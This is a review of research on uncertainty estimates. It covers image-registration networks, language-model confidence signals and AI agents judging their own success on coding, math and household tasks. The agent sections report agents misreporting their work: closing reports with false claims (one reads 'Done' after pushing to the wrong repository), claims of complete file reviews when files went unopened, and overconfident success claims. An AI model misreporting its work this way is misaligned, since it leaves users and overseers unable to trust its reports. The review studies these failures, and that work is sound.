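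A consistent error can make the estimated level of uncertainty badly wrong. *Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* (Rodrigo González, Bates and colleagues, 2026) trained a small second network to predict where the first would be uncertain, then concentrated further refinement there. The method was tested on MRI heart scans from 50 patients and ultrasound heart scans from 100. The most uncertain fifth of the pixels included 51% of the worst-matched fifth in MRI and 61% in ultrasound, compared with 20% by chance. But the worst-matched pixels were those with the largest difference in brightness, so the comparison shows only that the uncertainty predicts the fit.

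They also used the registrations to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, and gave each estimate a 95% interval.

| Scans | Average 95% interval | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 2.6 points | 14.9 points |
| Ultrasound | 1.7 points | 23.0 points |

The intervals would have to be many times wider to cover the typical error. Rodrigo González and colleagues found that their registrations consistently underestimated ejection fraction because they often missed part of the heart's movement. They built the intervals by adding random variation to the estimated movement, which doesn't correct for an estimate that is too small. Refinement still improved both the match in brightness and the overlap of the heart's outlines, which rose from 74% to 84% in the MRI scans. A better algorithm can therefore improve both fit and accuracy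 even when its stated uncertainty is far too low.

An uncertainty estimate can also be more useful for some organs than for others in the same patients. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Dose Accumulation in Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) reports on nine patients treated for cervical cancer. The researchers registered the scans in several ways, took the spread of the results as the uncertainty, and compared it with the distance between each organ's warped and true outlines. The average correlation was 0.63 for the tumor region and 0.66 for the bladder, but below 0.3 for the rectum. A radiotherapist who learned to trust the uncertainty at the bladder would trust it too much at the rectum.

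Another way to look for errors is to compare the results of different methods, which works best if the methods make different mistakes. *The Image-to-Physical Liver Registration Sparse Data Challenge* (Heiselman, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, two of them learned, on a silicone liver with 159 hidden steel beads. The two learned methods had average errors of 4.3 and 7.6 mm, compared with 3.1 and 3.3 mm for the best two methods, which simulated the mechanics of the organ. Errors at the beads were only weakly correlated between methods, and were most similar among the mechanical methods. Agreement between a network and a mechanical simulation should therefore be more reassuring than agreement between two mechanical simulations.

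#### Gaps in the evidence

Many learned methods provide no uncertainty to test. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) covers 41 methods for aligning flat images, such as X-rays, with three-dimensional scans, none of which estimates the uncertainty of an individual case. *Hierarchical uncertainty estimation* (2024) notes that most networks that do estimate uncertainty rely on general-purpose techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output changes. *Adaptive Conditional Contrast-Agnostic Deformable Image Registration with Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) warns that variance of this kind may not correlate with registration error.

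The evidence for registration networks is limited. Their uncertainty ranks points within an image better than chance, at least when the ground truth is a simulated or computed warp, but it was far too low in the heart study. None of these studies compares a network's uncertainty with its error at landmarks marked by experts. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of such data. The studies also don't test whether the uncertainty can rank cases of similar difficulty, such as the same anatomical point in many patients with similar scans.

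The existing landmarks are good enough to start with. Luo and colleagues screened more than 700 pairs of landmarks in two public sets of brain scans and flagged only 29 as possibly misplaced. But the two sets cover only 37 patients, which is too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With one data point per patient, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.57.

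## Confidence in single answers

A language model's confidence is easiest to test on questions with known answers, because a researcher can collect thousands of outcomes in a day. There are at least four signals of confidence, and the result depends heavily on which one the researcher uses.

### Four confidence signals

The first signal comes from the model's token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. Free text is harder because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers get low values, and different wordings of the same fact split the probability between them. A method called P(True) avoids these problems by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading off the probability of the token "true". All of these methods need token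 probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

These probabilities are usually well calibrated after a model has learned to predict text, but their calibration gets worse when developers train the model to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 points. In the smaller Qwen3 model, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. The chat format added almost 3 points to ECE on average.

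Stated confidence works with any model and requires only a few extra tokens. But the model generates the confidence number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number can reflect the wording of the prompt or how people usually write percentages.

Researchers measure agreement by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and counting how often the answers match. This catches random slips but not consistent mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers: a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In 42 attempts, DeepSeek V4 attributed it to the woman 25 times and to the right writer 4 times. A majority vote among five attempts would almost never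 have picked the right writer.

The last signal comes from the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. A researcher records them for many questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. A common form is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and the training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Such a classifier can pick up information that never reaches the text, but it requires access to the network and a supply of graded answers. It may also learn which topics are hard in its training data, which doesn't help on a new topic. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that classifiers of this kind detected errors well on familiar data sets but often failed to generalize to others.

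### Whether models can read their own internal states

If a model's activations contain information about its errors, the model could in principle use that information when stating its confidence. Some evidence suggests that models have limited access to their own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is more often than chance would explain but still unreliable, and detecting an inserted concept is a different task from judging whether an answer is right.

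A second experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggests that stated confidence is not just a report of an internal estimate. They showed the model each of the four options for an MMLU question, one at a time, either as the model's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. An estimate of whether an option is correct should not depend on who gave it, but the average stated percentage was 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 27 points for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers, and 16 points for P(True).

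This is strong evidence of a bias because only the apparent source of the answer changed. The benefit of correcting it is less certain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, which lowered ECE in their test. But three of the four options are always wrong, so only 25% of the answers in the test were correct, and almost anything that lowers confidence would lower ECE. In ordinary use, the same models choose the right option 58% to 83% of the time, so the correction could help less or even make some of them underconfident.

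Of the three tests for a confidence signal, the experiment mainly addresses the level.

### The level of stated confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest were questions that nobody could answer without special access, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models gave a probability with each answer.

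Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best model scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The Brier score depends on both the overall level of the probabilities and how well they rank right answers above wrong ones, so similar scores can hide different abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored $0.827\times0.173=0.143$. Its actual probabilities scored 0.040 better. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by reporting 70.5% for every answer. The volunteer's actual probabilities scored 0.103 better, perhaps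 because a quick search makes it fairly obvious whether you have found the answer.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compared average confidence with accuracy in each category, which tests the level directly. The better models were underconfident on the unanswerable questions. They usually reported 25% but guessed right much more often than that. The scores also imply some ability to rank answers across the mixed set, at least in the best models. They don't show whether the models could rank answers within a category, where the questions are more alike.

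Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested a harder task, in which six models had to find answers in a synthetic folder of financial documents. Each of the 41 questions required two to five linked lookups. In the "clean" condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the "buried" condition it also held many irrelevant ones. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition. Here are the buried results for two of the models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

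| Stated confidence | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right | GPT-5.6-sol: answers | GPT-5.6-sol: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 81 | 89% | 118 | 81% |
| 80–89 | 26 | 65% | 3 | 33% |
| 60–79 | 5 | 100% | 2 | 0% |
| 0–59 | 6 | 17% | 0 | – |

In the top band, GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 98.4%, 17 points above its accuracy. Fable 5's was 93.5%, less than 5 points above its accuracy. In the clean condition, Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in this band, while GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers in the band and got 83% of them right.

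The table also gives a rough measure of how well confidence ranks answers across the mixed set. If answers in the same band count as ties, the AUROC is 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6-sol. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 41 different questions.

The grading makes the exact level uncertain too. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers over formatting, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 verdicts across the twelve runs (six models in two conditions), or fewer than four per run on average. Closing GPT-5.6-sol's gap in the buried condition would take about 20 changed verdicts, so formatting alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But under a broader, provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 80 fell from 72% to about 50% across all six models.

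### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Apple lets app developers use a small language model that runs on the user's device. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested it on 2,900 factual questions. Its average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it was right only about 29% of the time, for an ECE of 0.70. Its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Three other small models had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52.

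Pandey and colleagues then looked for other cues a user could see, such as the answer's length, readability and hedging. A classifier using 15 of these cues reached an AUROC of only 0.55 on the Apple model's confident answers. Agreement among five samples worked much better.

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
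| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

When the model withheld answers on which its samples disagreed, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 43% to 83%. Confident made-up answers to questions with a false premise fell from 75% to 3%. Disagreement among samples therefore gave useful information about the model's errors that its stated confidence did not. The method requires several times as much computation and leaves more questions unanswered.

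The audit resolves the questions about level and about ranking across a mixed set. It doesn't show whether agreement between samples can rank answers to equally hard questions, because samples may disagree mainly on hard questions.

A user could also compare answers from different companies' models, but the models tend to fail on the same questions. In Sánchez's buried condition, correctness on each question had an average correlation between pairs of models of 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 with the provisional regrading.

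#### Small models with informative self-evaluation

Small models can do considerably better when the researcher reads their token probabilities. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compared nine scoring methods on five models, using questions about common misconceptions and academic subjects and questions from medical entrance exams. In the method that worked best on the medical questions, the model wrote four answers, chose one, and judged whether it was acceptable. The score was the probability of "yes" in that judgment minus the probability of "none of the above" when choosing.

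With this method, Ministral 3 3B, the smallest model, had an AUROC of 0.74 on the medical questions, although it got only 19% of them right. GPT-4.1's best AUROC on the same questions was 0.67, with an accuracy of 45%. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4.1 had the higher AUROC, at 0.71 to Ministral's 0.62. Accuracy fell as the questions became more specialized, but the quality of the ranking did not.

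Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results inflates both models' scores. With plain P(True), their AUROCs on the medical questions were nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some error. Even so, these results contradict the idea that a model's confidence can help identify its wrong answers only in subjects where the model does well. They also suggest that the near-chance results in the Apple audit come partly from the use of stated confidence. An earlier Ministral model of similar size scored 0.50 in that audit, although on different questions.

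An AUROC of 0.74 is less helpful than it may sound when most answers are wrong. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, only about half of the most confident tenth of Ministral's medical answers would be right. The study doesn't test whether a confidence score matches the chance that an answer is right. It mainly tests how well the scores rank answers to questions of varying difficulty.

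#### Choosing between two of its own solutions

Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much more negative result in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*. Thirteen models each wrote two solutions to a problem, chose the better one and stated their confidence in the choice. Three other language models voted on which solution was better. Across 17,420 choices, average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the model agreed with the vote than when it disagreed. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and data set, confidence was higher when the model disagreed.

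This result is weaker evidence about wrong answers than it seems, because the vote only records which solution the judges preferred. If both solutions are right, or both are wrong in the same way, the preference may depend on style, and even a model that judged correctness perfectly could not predict it. When Woo and colleagues kept only the unanimous votes, the gap was still just 0.008, so disagreement among the judges doesn't explain the whole result. Eleven of the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only commercial model was Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024.

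A small gap in average confidence doesn't prove that the ranking is poor. A model whose confidence was always 0.905 when right and 0.900 when wrong would have the same gap and a perfect AUROC. The many reversed gaps make such good ranking unlikely here. The results for JiuZhang3.0-7B show the ranking more directly. Its confidence was about 50% on just over half of its choices, and 49% of those matched the judges' choices. On most of the others, its confidence was about 98.5%, and 58% matched. These figures give an AUROC of roughly 0.54.

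The level of confidence can be checked more directly. It was badly wrong at the top of the scale, even though this model had the lowest ECE of those compared. Woo and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.049 for it, but the figures above imply about 0.31 for individual choices, so their score probably uses averages over groups of questions. They calculated calibration within subjects and tried groupings by difficulty, but the confidence gap comes from pooled choices, so it can't be used for the third test.

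### Ranking answers of like difficulty

A model's confidence before it starts answering a question can reflect only the question, while its confidence afterward can also reflect the answer it gave. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) measured both for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 math problems and 400 logic puzzles. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model and subject | Before answering | After answering |
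|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, math | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, math | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 |

GPT-5.4's gains from seeing its answers were small and within the margin of error, so most of its ability to rank answers may come from recognizing hard questions. Claude's confidence on math problems went from useless to quite informative once it had an answer to assess. Claude may have noticed a mistake in its working, or simply seen that the problem was hard. On logic puzzles, seeing the answer made Claude's calibration worse, raising its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.34 to 0.47.

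Kale's results answer the question about level and show how well each model ranks answers within a subject. Ranking within a subject is closer to the third test than an AUROC over all subjects would be, although trivia questions differ greatly in difficulty. Kale also tested distribution shift by translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, which barely changed the models' calibration. Calibration got much worse on 201 new questions about local events, so missing knowledge seems to have been a bigger problem than the language.

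Lee's study comes closest to comparing repeated attempts at the same question, because it used the same three exam answers throughout. In five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. Confidence levels also varied widely between models. In the basic version of the task, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the texts correctly with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 matched 23% correctly with a confidence of 88%.

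In Lee's results, most of these models fail the third test, but only on a very narrow task. Lee chose the three texts because they go against stereotypes about age, so a model that relies on those stereotypes will be confidently wrong. The calculation also pools the three texts and four versions of the prompt, which leaves small differences in difficulty. The same experiment with several hundred ordinary questions, each asked many times, would be far more informative.

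Sánchez's study is suited to such a test because it has three attempts per question and labels difficulty in advance by the number of lookups. The published confidence bands don't separate the attempts by question or difficulty, but they do show that GPT-5.6-sol's confidence barely changed with difficulty. In the clean condition, its accuracy fell from 100% on questions with two lookups to 67% on those with five, yet it never reported a confidence below 90.

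### Declining to answer

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark for this called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, but not refusals. It also has a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

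$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

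A user who receives an answer needs a different figure, the share of given answers that are wrong. The main score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common, so it appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% then imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 and gets 68% right, which implies that it gets 22% wrong. Leaving out partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers would be wrong, compared with 24% of Fable's. Fable answers more questions correctly, but a user has more reason to check its answers.

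None of these figures is enough to complete any of the three tests. The benchmark doesn't collect probabilities, so it can't test the level. It also doesn't record what a model would have answered to the questions it declined, so nobody can tell whether it declined the right ones. A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. The rate reflects how readily a model guesses, which developers can change without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

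That willingness can change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean the trend reversed, because the company had since removed questions that had become too easy.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 92% matches its behavior in Sánchez's test, where it was almost always highly confident. Anthropic's Fable 5 was fairly well calibrated in that test, but the figures for its successor, Fable 5.1, imply a hallucination rate of about 69%. The comparison is loose because the versions and tasks differ, but a model may still guess when it isn't asked about its confidence, even if it can state its doubts reasonably well on request.

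## How AI systems judge their success on long tasks

An AI agent that repairs a program may read files, edit code and run commands for fifteen minutes before it declares the work finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that one failed step can ruin the whole attempt, however confident the agent is in the other steps. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake. The task succeeds 55% of the time if each step succeeds 98% of the time, but 21% of the time if each step succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that puts its success rate per step at 98% when it is really 95% would therefore overestimate its chance of finishing the task by 33 percentage points.

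Real agents fix some of their mistakes, but only the ones they notice, and they can easily miss a mistake when the work passes every check they can see.

### Passing the visible checks

A coding agent usually keeps editing until its own tests pass, so these tests act like the fiducials in surgical navigation. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build up a program feature by feature, compares them with hidden tests of the same work. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's last test run had succeeded, and 47.9% passed when it had failed. This is the closest parallel to the navigation result because the comparison holds the task constant and the agent has already adjusted its work to fit the tests.

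An agent that misunderstands a requirement can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and its test, so the program passes. Agents also struggle to write reliable tests. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents wrote checks from written specifications for 291 tasks. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a program that broke the specification on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%. Tests that come with a task have gaps too. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 221 of the 644 agent-written patches (sets of code changes) that passed the functional tests broke constraints from code review.

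Users often see only the agent's closing report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session in the study, an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the change the user wanted was still missing.

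An agent's report can contradict evidence the agent already has. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review sets of files. The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Each agent's context recorded which files it had opened, so missing information can't explain the false claims.

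### One hundred coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of success. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, three leading models of the time. Each model attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change, on average, 107 lines across four files.

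A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, it saw the task and could read the existing code. During the work, it saw the record so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterward, it saw the finished patch and could explore the changed code. In another version of this final review, the agent was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The reviewing agents could read files but not run the tests.

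The table gives the average estimate, followed by the AUROC.

| Model (true success rate) | Before | After | After, bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high overall in every case. Always answering 50%, whatever the task, would give a Brier score of 0.25, and all the estimates in the table did worse. The best were Claude's with the bug-finding prompt, which scored 0.26.

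Ranking was also weak. The AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, even though the reviewer had strictly more information, including the finished patch. None of these differences is statistically significant. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals are wide. GPT's 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. After seeing a neat-looking patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

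Estimating success before the work starts resembles predicting target registration error from the marker layout, while reviewing the work afterward resembles reading fiducial registration error off the monitor. The early estimate can use only the features of the task. The reviewer sees work from which the coding agent has already removed the faults it could find, and a reviewer built on the same model is likely to overlook the ones that remain. But the intervals do not rule out a moderately useful signal.

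#### Doubts during the work

The models' estimates of their chances of success fell as they worked, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet." Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate of 27%. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%.

These doubts did little to distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other, and Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its estimates came closer to its actual success rate but were no better at separating successes from failures. Gemini was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

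#### The bug-finding prompt

The bug-finding prompt lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models. In one task, a patch that failed had added a field to a list of data to fetch from a library catalog. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, found that a later function would leave the field out of the output, and gave it 25%.

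But when most attempts fail, anything that lowers all the estimates will improve calibration, even if the reviewer finds no real bugs. So Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the prompt lowered estimates for successful and failed patches.

| Model | Drop for successes | Drop for failures | AUROC, ordinary to bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
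| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered all estimates by about the same amount. Recalibrating the ordinary estimates worked much better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the prompt. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates dropped more for failures, which suggests the reviewers found real faults, but with so few tasks the difference could also be chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09, respectively). The prompt also roughly doubled the cost of a review.

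Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work, all three models' estimates of success fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, but the shared prediction was right for only 13% of those tasks. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so nearly all the shared predictions must have been of success. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

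A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. In a small test with 25 tasks, Gemini's average confidence was 91% in GPT's patches and 72% in its own. GPT's average confidence was 23 points higher in its own patches than in Gemini's, but GPT's patches also succeeded more often in the main study.

### One hundred open conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence in mathematics but a more useful ranking. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model chose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, gave a probability for each, and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13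 that had already been resolved or had faulty statements, leaving 87.

The model's stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it found nine. A computer checked the proofs in the formal language Lean. The Brier score was 0.351, again worse than predicting 50% every time. Success was still more common at the higher probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.714.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
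|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher (24%) and five of the other 70 (7%). It was therefore 3.3 times as likely to solve the top-rated problems, and a mathematician with time for only some of the list would have done well to start with those. If the ratings were unrelated to success, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time.

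Even that figure was calculated as if the problems were unrelated, but the nine solutions came from only six groups of closely related problems. When Khaitan and colleagues kept such groups together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance. They also didn't establish that the model spent the same effort on every problem. If it worked harder on the problems it rated highly, the extra effort could have produced part of the ranking.

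Two facts support the ranking. The model had discarded every problem it rated below 50%, which should make the remaining ones harder to rank. Eight of the nine solutions came from the half of the list with lesser-known conjectures, but the AUROC within that half was 0.73, so the difference between the halves doesn't explain the result.

The failures often began with real progress. The model gave itself an 85% chance of proving a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the problem to showing that two quantities have particular signs, but could not show that they do. Another conjecture was written so that a parameter could be zero, in which case its central equation imposed no condition. The model disproved the conjecture as written, which left the intended one open. The researchers excluded this result, but an automatic check of the written statement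 would have counted it as a success.

These probabilities depend only on the problem, like the error that engineers predict from a marker layout. But the registration formula gets the average error roughly right, while the model predicted six times as many solutions as it found.

### Tasks with a visible outcome

An agent can judge its success better after a task if it can look at the result. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 100 simulated household tasks, which ranged from waving a hand to cleaning a stain and then sitting down. The models received first-person images and written data about visible objects. In about half of the runs, the simulator made something go wrong, such as a dropped object or a door that didn't open. Before, during and after each task, the models reported which requirements they expected to meet or had met, and how confident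 they were in each report.

All eight models were more accurate in their reports after the task than in their forecasts before it. The reports were also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.09 to 0.35, compared with 0.14 to 0.55 for the forecasts. Ranking improved less consistently, with the AUROC rising for five models and falling for three. The average AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.80. This AUROC measures whether a model is more confident when its report is right, including when it correctly reports failure, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for coding.

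An agent can check its success by looking at the room at the end of a task, much as a surgeon can check a navigation system by touching a landmark left out of the fit. The check works only if the agent looks at the right thing, and models often didn't. One had to eat a piece of bread, ate an eggplant instead, and reported progress with 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread, inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, and reported progress with 88% confidence while the bread lay in view on the floor. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated their current progress by 11 to 22 percentage points.

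Results were similar in robot manipulation. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote code to control a robot arm and said at the end whether they had succeeded. They had camera images and contact feedback but not the official verdict. An agent built on OpenAI's Astra claimed success on 54 of its 55 successful attempts and on 15% of its failed ones. Two agents built on Anthropic's Opus claimed success on 34% and 27% of their failed attempts. Scoring a claim of success as 1 and anything else as 0 gives AUROCs of 0.92 for the Astra agent and 0.82 and 0.81 for the Opus agents. These figures may slightly overstate how well the agents judged their success, because some attempts ran out of time before the agent could make a claim.

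### Repeated attempts at the same task

The studies so far mostly compare different tasks, so their AUROCs partly reflect how well a model recognizes hard tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) also compared many attempts at the same task. It used two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and the much larger GLM-5.2 on tasks that require typing commands into a computer, such as setting up a server.

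Each model first forecast its chance of success from the task description alone. The forecasts were too high by 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, 22 to 24 for Tmax and 38 to 41 for Qwen. On the easier of two benchmarks, their Brier scores were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40, respectively. Each model would have scored about the same by giving its average forecast for every task, so varying the forecast by task had no net benefit. The forecasts may still have ranked the tasks somewhat correctly, because varying forecasts too much can cancel out the benefit of a good ranking.

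The models then reviewed finished work. Qwen made 32 attempts at each task, and all three models scored every attempt from a log of its commands and their output. The researchers took the attempt each model scored highest. On the easier benchmark, a random pick succeeds 42% of the time, and a perfect reviewer's pick would succeed 85% of the time. GLM-5.2's picks succeeded 65% of the time, just over half of the possible gain, and the small models' picks succeeded 54% to 55% of the time. On one task that Qwen solved only once, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked.

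In Datteri and Dawant's simulation, choosing the registration with the lowest FRE brought no improvement, so these reviews contain information that FRE lacks. But choosing the best of 32 attempts magnifies a weak signal. If half the attempts at a task succeed, and the scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal spread, a reviewer needs an AUROC of about 0.65 within that task to achieve GLM-5.2's share of the possible gain, and less than 0.6 to achieve the small models' share. Tasks with fewer successes would require somewhat higher values. The same reviewer would be much less useful to someone with a single attempt to judge.

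*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can judge how stable its conclusions are. GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 data sets on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). It answered each question 100 times, with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as extra columns of irrelevant data. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer.

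The rank correlation between the estimate and the actual share was 0.34. The correlation fell to 0.18 when the researchers shuffled the data so that there was nothing to find. If the values were roughly normally distributed, the supervising agent would put two random analyses in the right order about 62% of the time with the original data and 56% with the shuffled data.

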